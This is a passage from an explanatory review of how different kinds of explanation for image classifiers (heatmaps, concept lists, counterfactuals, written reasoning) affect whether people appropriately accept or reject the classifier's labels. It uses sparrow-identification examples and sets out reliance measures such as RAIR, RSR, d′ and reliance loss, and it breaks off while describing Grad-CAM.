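# How the type of explanation affects human reliance on image classifiers

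## What the explanations are and what it means to rely on a classifier

An image classifier is a computer model that labels what an image shows, usually with a score for each possible label. People use classifiers to identify birds from phone photographs, monitor wildlife and look for signs of disease in X-rays, and in many of these uses a person makes the final decision. A modern classifier computes its label using millions of learned numbers, so a person cannot simply inspect them to see why it gave that label. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have developed methods that add an explanation to the label, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a list of features, an altered picture or a few sentences of text. The practical question is whether these explanations help people accept the classifier's correct labels and reject its wrong ones, and whether this depends on the type of explanation.

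### A label and a score

A classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. Given a new photograph, it turns the colour values of the pixels into a score for every label on a fixed list and returns the label with the highest score. Many interfaces show that score as a percentage and call it the model's confidence.

Much of the research on explanations uses Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) took the pictures for its experiment from CUB. The other common source is ImageNet, a much larger collection that covers everyday objects and animals. Most people can see whether a photograph shows a teapot, but few can tell one small brown bird from another. For this reason, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, a framework for testing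 explanations on people, preferred birds when they wanted participants to depend on the explanation. Sparrows are especially hard to tell apart. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists Nelson's Sharp-tailed Sparrow, wrongly labeled as Le Conte's Sparrow or Savannah Sparrow, among the birds that most confused its participants.

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) includes a photograph of a Chipping Sparrow that the classifier mislabelled as Baird's Sparrow. A Chipping Sparrow has a plain grey breast and, in summer, a rust-coloured cap, while Baird's Sparrow has a streaked breast and a buff-coloured head. When users directed the classifier to other parts of the picture, the label changed to Clay-colored Sparrow, then Vesper Sparrow, then Savannah Sparrow, but never to Chipping Sparrow.

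A user who knows little about birds might see the first of those labels with a score attached: "Baird's Sparrow, 90%". Such a score should match how often similar predictions are correct. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that a confidence of 80%, for example, should mean that about 80% of a large number of similar predictions are correct. Researchers call a model calibrated when its scores match its success rates in this way. People tend to read the score instead as the chance that this particular label is right. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who may do less follow-up checking after seeing 90% beside a finding of a malignant lesion.

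Even if the bird classifier is perfectly calibrated, its scores describe groups of predictions and cannot show the user which ones are wrong. Of a hundred photographs that each score 90%, about ten have the wrong label, and those ten have the same score as the other ninety. Real models can also be poorly calibrated, and Gharoun and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to give scores that are too high. Averages can hide this, because a group of predictions may look well calibrated overall while some of the wrong ones have very high scores. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) observe in *FALCON-Discover* that people see one prediction and one confidence value at a time, and are least likely to inspect the confident errors. Their tests used tables of data, but the observation applies equally to images.

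The score is still useful, because a low one is a good reason to look again. In interviews for *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), several users of Merlin, a popular bird identification app, said they wanted the app to display a score. The score is least helpful when a wrong label gets a high one, which is when users most need a warning. Explanations are supposed to help in those cases.

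### Four explanations of the same label

Suppose the user asks why the classifier returned "Baird's Sparrow" and sees four answers in turn. The answers below are invented, but each has the form that real methods produce.

The first is a saliency heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that raised the predicted label's score. Here it is red over the bird's head and breast. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. This heatmap is only a claim of that kind, so it doesn't show what about the breast mattered. The model may have responded to streaks, to a shadow that resembles streaks, or to the outline of the body, and the overlay could look the same in each case. One Merlin user interviewed by Kim and colleagues asked of a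 highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Others complained that the colour covered the bird.

A concept-based explanation accounts for the label in terms of named features that people recognise. The user reads that "streaked breast" and "brown back" counted in favour of Baird's Sparrow and that "rust-coloured cap" counted against it, perhaps with a number beside each. This is more specific than the heatmap, and the user can check it, for example by looking at the breast and seeing that it has no streaks. The explanation usually omits where in the photograph the model found each feature and which pattern of pixels set off the detection. The numbers may also be hard to interpret, and one Merlin user asked, "Is 1.7 good?" The list may not show whether the classifier used these concepts to compute the label. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and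 then computes the label from those concepts alone. Other methods attach concepts afterwards to a classifier that never used them as a separate step. The two lists can look identical on a screen, and two of the Merlin users who knew something about explanation methods asked which kind they were looking at.

The user then sees the same photograph with the bird's cap changed to a deeper rust colour, and the label changes to Chipping Sparrow. This is a counterfactual explanation, which shows a changed image, or names a small change, that would have produced another label. It is a type of causal explanation, which identifies parts or features of an image that change the label when altered or removed. The heatmap and the concept list concern what contributed to the label the classifier gave, whereas the altered photograph concerns how it would have labelled a different picture. The altered photograph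 does not show how many other changes would also have changed the label, whether the editing altered anything besides the cap, or which label is right. The user learns that cap colour affects which of the two labels this model gives this photograph, but she still needs a field guide to find out whether it distinguishes the two species.

The last of the four types is written reasoning, such as "This is a Baird's Sparrow because it has a streaked breast and a buff-coloured head." It is the closest of the four to what a human expert would offer, and the word "because" implies that these features produced the label. But a reader can't tell from the sentence how it was generated. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested a chest X-ray system on clinicians. The system's model first predicts a finding, then generates a sentence from that finding and its internal representation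 of the image, so the sentence plays no part in choosing the label. Other models write their reasoning before the label, but how much the label depends on that reasoning remains uncertain.

Some systems explain a classification by showing training photographs that resemble the user's own, or by matching patches of the user's photograph to patches of training photographs. Both kinds of explanation rely on resemblance, and the user has to work out which similarities affected the classification.

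### Reliance and trust

A user relies on the classifier when she writes its label in her notebook because the classifier gave it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is an observable action, not a feeling or an opinion. Following wrong advice is overreliance, so a user who records Baird's Sparrow has overrelied. If the classifier had correctly returned Chipping Sparrow and she had rejected it, she would have underrelied. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to the one Parasuraman and Riley drew in 1997 between the misuse and disuse of automation, and adds that overreliance is typically unintentional. People usually overrely because they fail to notice that the advice is bad.

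Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use this definition in their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, but find that researchers still use the term in several ways. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether to judge each decision or the overall result. Schemmer and colleagues describe an older view from automation research, in which a person who is right half the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time, because that gives the best overall performance. If each decision is judged separately, the same person overrelies on the machine every time it is wrong.

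Which view makes sense depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that a person could detect. If they are random, nobody can do better than to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the machine. If some are systematic, a person may learn to recognise them, and the person and the machine together may outperform either one alone. Schemmer and colleagues adopt the case-by-case view for this second situation. Explanations can help only in this situation, because an explanation can improve a user's choices only if it makes some errors recognisable. To measure whether that happens, many studies ask for a person's answer both before and after the advice, so that they can distinguish following the classifier from having already agreed with it.

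Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work on AI still cites, distinguishes trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". It defines trust as the expectation that a person or a machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. This attitude influences behaviour but doesn't determine it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. Another customer may trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation. Similarly, the user with the sparrow may have a low opinion of the app but accept its label because she has no field guide with her. Lee and See name other influences on behaviour, including workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability.

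Experiments that ask people to rate their trust therefore do not measure what those people would do when the classifier gives a wrong label. Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs, rather than high trust for its own sake. They give industrial examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

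### Faithful, plausible and correct

People who call an explanation "good" may mean that it is faithful, plausible or correct. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for keeping these two separate and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives people a false picture that they have no reason to question. Explanation correctness is whether the explanation's statements about the image are true. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate it separately from the correctness of the label.

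An example from the experiment by Morrison and colleagues shows that an explanation's factual correctness, plausibility and faithfulness can differ. The classifier labelled a Cerulean Warbler correctly, but the generated description gave it a grey head, which that species does not have. The explanation was factually wrong, but it would still seem plausible to somebody who does not know warblers, since it reads like an entry in a field guide. The description alone does not show whether it is faithful. The network may have represented blue feathers as grey, or the text generator may have produced a phrase that often occurs in descriptions of small birds.

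An explanation can also be faithful but look absurd. Suppose the classifier labelled the sparrow largely because of the twig it sits on, and the heatmap highlights the twig. The absurdity is useful because it gives the user a reason to doubt the label.

An experiment can show, however, that an explanation helped people without showing that it was faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with those highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help either, because anyone who could judge that by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

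Researchers use "correct" to mean different things when they describe explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" for what most others call faithfulness. Morrison and colleagues counted a written explanation as correct if it matched the standard description of the predicted species. "A streaked breast" would then be a correct explanation for the label Baird's Sparrow even though the bird in the photograph has no streaks. Kayser and colleagues' rule would make it incorrect, because they judge an explanation against the facts of the image. The two rules are most likely to give different results when the label is wrong, which is also when overreliance can occur.

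### The hope and the worry

The case for explanations assumes that when a label is wrong, its explanation will often look wrong too. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues list what explanations should do for someone deciding whether a label is right, and helping that person notice a mistake comes first. The Merlin users similarly told Kim and colleagues that they would feel surer of a label if the heatmap fell on "the right things", and more sceptical if it fell on an artefact in the photograph or if a concept list included a long beak on a bird without one. In the sparrow example, such a user reads "streaked breast", sees that the breast is plain grey and rejects the label.

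But she has to look, and know what counts as a streak. A user who does neither will still find a label with reasons more persuasive than a label alone. One Merlin user feared that a convincing explanation for a misidentified bird would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn, and another that it would encourage them to "double down" on the error. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that in some experiments where explanations appeared to improve decisions, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so the explanations may only have persuaded people to follow it blindly. Doing so raises their scores as long as the AI is usually right, but they no longer catch its mistakes.

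The same method can produce both outcomes, depending on which explanation accompanies which label. Kayser and colleagues name the four combinations. A factually poor explanation is "revealing" when the label is wrong, because it can expose the error, and "confusing" when the label is right, because it may lead people to reject good advice. A factually good explanation is "convincing" when the label is right and "misleading" when it is wrong. A misleading explanation is easy to construct for the sparrow. "This bird has a brown, streaked back and a short, conical bill" is true of the Chipping Sparrow in the photograph, but it is also true of a Baird's Sparrow. If the classifier answers "Baird's Sparrow", a user who checks every word of the explanation against the picture will find nothing wrong and may write down the wrong bird with more confidence than before.

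## How reliance and calibrated trust are measured

To learn whether a label or its explanation changed a user's answer, an experimenter has to know what she would have answered without it.

### One answer or two

The simpler way to measure an explanation's effect on reliance is a concurrent experiment, which compares groups of people. Participants see the photograph, the label and any explanation together, and answer once. A randomly chosen group sees the photograph and label without an explanation, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the explanation. Seeing everything together resembles ordinary use, since a bird app shows its label at once. But this design measures only average effects, so it can't show which participants changed their minds about which photographs.

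In a sequential experiment, each participant first classifies an image unaided, for example by naming the bird in a photograph. She then sees the classifier's label and explanation for the same image, and keeps her answer or changes it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used this design with 249 participants, who answered multiple-choice logic questions instead of classifying images. The design works only if people take the first answer seriously, so the researchers disabled the submit button for 30 seconds on each question and added three attention checks.

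Asking people for their own answer first may also change how they treat the advice. He and colleagues note that Buçinca and colleagues had used this step, among others, to reduce overreliance, and that such steps worked better than simple explanations. However, when Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, they found no clear difference in accuracy between those who saw the algorithm's prediction from the start and those who first made their own. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses that experiment. The effect may depend on the task, so until someone has checked it for a given task, a rate of overreliance from a sequential experiment may be too low for an app that shows its label straight away.

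### Eight possible outcomes

The user's first answer, the classifier's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares three sets of names that researchers use for them. The last column of the table below adds counts from an invented experiment, in which one user decides which of two sparrow species is shown in each of 100 photographs. Her first answer is right for 70 photographs, the classifier's advice is right for 80, and her final answer is right for 78.

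| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 11 |
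| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 55 |

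In the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter, and every correct final answer counts as appropriate reliance. That includes the 55 photographs in the last row, even though the user would have named those birds correctly without the app. This is Casolin and colleagues' main objection to the view.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view in 2023 to deal with this. They consider only the four rows in which either the user or the classifier, but not both, was right at the start. In those rows the user has to choose between her own answer and the advice, and she can choose well or badly.

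The dominance view comes from Cabitza and colleagues (2023), who wanted to know whether a technology leads people to better or worse decisions. They name all eight combinations, and some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person gives up a wrong answer for correct advice, which is a good use of the advice in the other two views.

This way of scoring reliance fits two-option tasks best. Suppose a user choosing among 200 species is told that a Chipping Sparrow is a Baird's Sparrow, rejects this, and writes "Vesper Sparrow". The traditional view counts this as overreliance because the advice and her final answer are both wrong, even though she did not follow the advice. Or suppose her answer before seeing the advice was also wrong, but the explanation draws her attention to the bird's rust-coloured cap and she works out the correct species herself.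 The explanation has helped her more than the label did, but the appropriateness view leaves this case out.

### From outcomes to rates

Researchers turn these counts into rates by dividing each one by the number of cases in which that outcome could have occurred. The table applies the common formulas to the same 100 photographs. The last five formulas come from He and colleagues, who took RAIR and RSR from Schemmer and colleagues.

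| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Cases of following wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice | 11 ÷ 20 = 55% |
| Underreliance | Cases of rejecting correct advice ÷ all cases with correct advice | 11 ÷ 80 = 14% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |
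| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers in cases of initial disagreement ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 23 ÷ 40 = 57.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice | 14 ÷ 25 = 56% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice | 9 ÷ 15 = 60% |

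The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. Raees and Papangelis divide both overreliance and underreliance by the cases of initial disagreement, and they count overreliance only when a person changes a correct first answer to a wrong one. The user's overreliance is then 6 ÷ 40, or 15%, and her underreliance is 11 ÷ 40, or 27.5%, whereas overreliance was her larger problem under the formulas in the table. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check what each one divided by.

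RAIR and RSR should be read together. In the example, the user was wrong and the classifier right about 25 photographs, and she switched to the classifier's answer for 14 of them, a RAIR of 56%. She was right and the classifier wrong about 15, and she kept her answer for 9, an RSR of 60%. If she had always switched, her RAIR would have been 100% and her RSR 0%. If she had never switched, her RAIR would have been 0% and her RSR 100%. When an explanation raises RAIR, it could mean that the user got better at recognising good advice or only that she became more willing to switch. Checking whether RSR fell helps to distinguish the two.

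Cabitza and colleagues use odds instead of shares. Their measure of automation bias is the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds of keeping it, both taken over all the cases. For this user it is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (9 ÷ 91), or about 0.65. A value above 1 would mean that she gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than she kept them. Their measure of "detrimental algorithmic aversion" is the odds of refusing correct advice when her first answer was wrong, divided by the odds of accepting it, again over all the cases. Here it is (11 ÷ 89) ÷ (14 ÷ 86), or about 0.76, which is below 1 because she accepted such corrections more often than she refused them.

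### When accuracy rises and discrimination falls

Many experiments report accuracy, but an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people spot the classifier's errors. Suppose two groups classify 100 photographs in a concurrent experiment with two possible labels, and the classifier is right about 80. People who see only the classifier's label accept 80% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. They get 64 photographs right by accepting and 12 by rejecting, so their accuracy is 76%. People who also see explanations accept 90% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. They get 72 right by accepting and 8 by rejecting, so their accuracy is 80%.

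The explanations raised accuracy by four points, but they also raised the number of wrong labels that people accepted from 8 to 12. Somebody who accepted every label without looking at the photographs would also have scored 80%, the same as the group with explanations. The gain also depends on how often the classifier is right. If people behaved the same way but the classifier were right about only two-thirds of the photographs, both groups would score 73%. Below two-thirds, the group with explanations would do worse. Experimenters can choose how often the classifier is right. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, the advice was set to be correct on four of every six questions.

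Signal detection theory measures a user's ability to tell a classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones separately from her general willingness to accept labels. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Applied to advice, the theory assumes that each label gives the user an impression of how right it seems. Correct labels seem more right on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong labels seem more right than some correct ones. The user accepts a label if it seems right enough to pass her threshold. Her discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong labels, in standard deviations. Her response bias, written c, shows where she sets the threshold.

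Neither quantity is visible, but both follow from the two acceptance rates. If H is the share of correct labels that she accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong labels that she accepts (the false alarm rate), then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the label-only group, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. For the group with explanations it is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. Meanwhile c falls from −0.29 to −0.77, and a negative value means a tendency to accept. The explanations made people more willing to accept labels of both kinds and slightly worse at telling them apart. If people had become equally willing to accept wrong labels without that loss of discrimination, they would have accepted 91% of the correct ones and scored about 81%. A difference as small as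 0.06 could easily be chance in a real experiment, but there would be no sign of the improvement that explanations are supposed to bring.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for written explanations. They raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave combined advice and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also detected no difference between the effect of explanations on following correct advice and their effect on following wrong advice. The researchers warn against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

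The threshold matters as well as the discrimination, and the best threshold depends on the circumstances. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for people who check AI output. They should reject an item when the evidence favours an error by more than a certain ratio:

β* = [P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of accepting a correct item + cost of rejecting it) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of missing it)]

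If all these values and costs are equal and the classifier is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4, so the user should reject a label only if what she sees is at least four times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is correct. On this account, a user over-relies on the classifier when she requires stronger evidence to reject a label than the stakes justify.

By this rule, the group with explanations was too suspicious, even though it accepted 60% of the wrong labels. If both kinds of error were equally bad, people with the group's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones would have done best to accept about 97% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy between 81% and 82%. A radiologist with the same acceptance rates as the group could be much too trusting, because missing a tumour may be far worse than rechecking a healthy patient.

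A participant who sees only five wrong labels may accept none of them, and z of a zero rate is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual remedy of adding half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 5 into 0.5 out of 6, or 8%.

In a concurrent experiment, d′ also reflects what people already know. In a two-option task, someone who ignores the classifier and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the classifier is right, will agree with 70% of its correct labels and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. Comparing randomly assigned groups solves part of the problem, because the groups should have about the same knowledge. A sequential experiment allows a sharper test, since the researcher can calculate d′ from only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the classifier's. With two options, H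 then equals RAIR, and F equals 100% minus RSR.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including diagnoses of skin lesions by dermatologists. When people disagreed with correct advice, they switched to it 34% of the time. When they disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people told good advice from bad rather poorly and mostly stayed with their first answer. Four of the datasets also included conditions with explanations, which showed no clear pattern of better discrimination.

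In another arrangement, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48. On these rough averages, they were hardly better than people who received advice at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. The arrangement was more accurate mainly because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often than advised people did, and the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

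### How far people fall short of the best possible result

A d′ of 0.43 is low, but it doesn't measure how many birds or tumours people got wrong as a result. Guo and colleagues measure the same two problems by the score people lose. Their baseline is the score from always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's, whichever is higher. For the user with 100 photographs in the first example, the baseline is 80, because the classifier alone gets 80 right. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case. The user, the classifier or both were right about 95 photographs, so the benchmark can be at most 95. Combining the two could therefore add at most 15 to the baseline.

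The user scored 78, which is 17 short of the benchmark. To divide up this loss, Guo and colleagues ask how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to switch to the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The user switched in 20 of the 40 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker with 20 switches would use them all where the classifier was right, but it was right in 25 disagreements, so she would still miss five and score 90. In general, with R for the benchmark, Rᵐ for this restricted benchmark, B for the person's actual score and Δ for the benchmark minus the baseline:

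Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

The user's reliance loss is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, because she switched somewhat too rarely. Her discrimination loss is larger, at 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80, because she switched on the wrong photographs. The framework also settles the earlier disagreement between formulas. She sided with the classifier in 50% of disagreements and should have done so in 62.5%, so in this sense she underrelied, even though she followed 55% of its wrong labels.

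A benchmark of 95 is an upper limit, because it assumes that the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right. In reality, she would know only what she could infer from the photograph and the two answers. With real data, Guo and colleagues calculate this upper limit and also a lower figure, which they obtain by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group. They also observe that an explanation cannot improve the ideal decision-maker's score, because it contains nothing she could not already infer from the case and the advice, so explanations can only help real people get closer to the benchmark.

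Their reanalysis of two well-known experiments on text shows why the division is useful. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong answers and rejecting its right ones. People therefore needed help recognising the AI's errors, and warning them to trust it less would have done little good.

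In the other experiment, Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that human judgement could add almost nothing, so Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. They still found that participants who learned the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap over the text, though the two groups had similar reliance losses.

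### Measuring trust and whether it is calibrated

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. A study by He and colleagues used two parts of the Trust in Automation questionnaire, one about a person's general tendency to trust such systems and one about their trust in the system at hand. Researchers can use such ratings to compare groups, but they cannot tell from the ratings alone whether trust is calibrated. A rating of four out of five does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so nobody can say whether it is too high for a classifier that is right 80% of the time.

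Researchers can give people classifiers of different quality and check whether their trust ratings change accordingly. They can also ask users to predict how many images a classifier will label correctly, then compare the prediction with the result. A user who expects it to get 90 of the next 100 birds right, when it gets 80, trusts it too much. But an accurate prediction shows only that her trust is right on average. As with a calibrated score, she can't use it to identify which labels to reject.

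He and colleagues measured how accurately participants judged their own performance. After each set of six questions, people estimated how many they had answered correctly with the AI's help, and the researchers subtracted the true number. Those who overestimated themselves tended to underrely on the AI. A tutorial that showed them their mistakes made their estimates more accurate, but the improvement in their reliance was not statistically significant. The tutorial also made the estimates of people who had underestimated themselves more accurate, but they then relied on the AI significantly less appropriately. The researchers suspect that the tutorial left them feeling superior to the AI.

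Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, a system that explains image recognition in a dialogue with the user, measured trust through people's predictions of the model's successes and failures. They define two quantities:

Justified positive trust = images that the person expected the model to get right, and it did ÷ all images that the model got right

Justified negative trust = images that the person expected the model to get wrong, and it did ÷ all images that the model got wrong

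Akula and colleagues had participants become familiar with how the model worked and then predict its output on new pictures, such as which parts of a human body it would detect. They scored each prediction part by part and averaged the results.

These measures are closer to calibrated trust than a questionnaire is, because each participant's answer about an image can be marked right or wrong. Like RAIR and RSR, they have to be read together, because a person who expects the model to succeed every time has 100% justified positive trust and no justified negative trust. Akula and colleagues also report a measure proportional to the sum of these two scores, which they call "reliance". The name is unfortunate, because participants only predicted what the model would do and had no advice to accept or reject. Always expecting success, always expecting failure and guessing at random all produce a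 sum of about 100%, so only a higher sum shows that a person can predict the model's errors. HIVE's agreement and distinction tasks are closer to an actual decision, because participants judge whether a label is correct or pick the correct one from several.

Self-reported reliance is a weak guide to actual behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who reported more reliance also used the AI's explanations somewhat more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance.

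### What researchers have measured in practice

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments published since 2018 and examined the 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen reported overreliance, but five of those did not report underreliance. In those five, overreliance could have fallen because people rejected more of both correct and incorrect advice, and the reported rates would not have shown this. Ten studies used RAIR, nine used RSR, eight used agreement fraction, eight used switch fraction and five used accuracy with initial disagreement.

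Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Most of what is known about appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Twenty studies relied on novices, mostly online crowd workers, rather than people who would use such systems at work, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. The tasks included identifying birds and leaves, but also approving loans, planning trips and solving mazes.

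These differences make the results hard to combine. Raees and Papangelis found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. They call for common measures. Judging by the examples above, a study should at least report how often people accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, with the number of cases behind each figure. Readers can use these figures to calculate accuracy for any classifier, as well as d′ and c. If people also answered before seeing the advice, the same figures for cases where their answer differed from the advice would give RAIR and RSR.

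### Why ratings of explanations cannot stand in for behaviour

Experiments on reliance are slow and expensive, and asking people what they think of explanations is much easier. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) did this for the PASTA benchmark in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They applied 20 explanation methods to image classifiers, and 24 trained annotators gave 633,000 ratings of the results on 1,000 images. Four questions concerned the explanation itself: whether it matched how the annotator would explain the label, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of different backgrounds could understand it. Two more asked how much the explanation changed after a change to the image. On all four questions about the explanation itself, annotators preferred saliency heatmaps to the concept lists of concept bottleneck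 models.

Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model to predict such ratings, so that developers could score a new explanation without asking anyone. On whether an explanation matched the annotator's own, predicted and actual ratings correlated at about 0.5, while a single annotator's ratings correlated with the most common rating at 0.84. On whether an explanation was easy to understand, predicted and actual ratings correlated at about 0.25 at best. Even a perfect predictor would predict only what people like, because none of the six questions asked annotators to judge whether the classifier's label was right, or to accept or reject it.

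Kazmierczak and colleagues tested what can happen when a developer aims for high ratings. They took a method that builds heatmaps by covering parts of an image and measuring how the classifier's score changes, and altered it to favour heatmaps with high predicted ratings. With a moderate weight on the ratings, the heatmaps seemed a little more precise. With the ratings alone, the method began to highlight areas that had not mattered to the classifier and to leave out others that had. For one picture of a building, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The researchers point out that such a method neglects the model's true behaviour and may not produce useful explanations.

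Experiments that measured both what people thought of explanations and how well they made decisions with them have found that the two don't always match. Casolin and colleagues tested feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and a combination of both on 274 participants. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong advice. Casolin and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which participants often said that feature-based explanations were easier to use but made more accurate decisions with examples.

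## How heatmaps are computed and what viewers learn from them

Heatmaps are among the most widely used explanations for image classifiers, and they are usually made with a method called Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier, and other researchers have since adapted it to newer designs. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of people working with heatmaps, 39 of which used Grad-CAM.

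### From feature maps to a coloured overlay

A convolutional network processes a photograph in layers of filters. Each filter responds to a particular visual pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where that pattern appears and low elsewhere. Filters in the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers respond to larger ones such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because its filters respond to the most complex patterns and its maps still show where those patterns appear. In VGG-16, one of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, each of these maps is a 14-by-14 grid.

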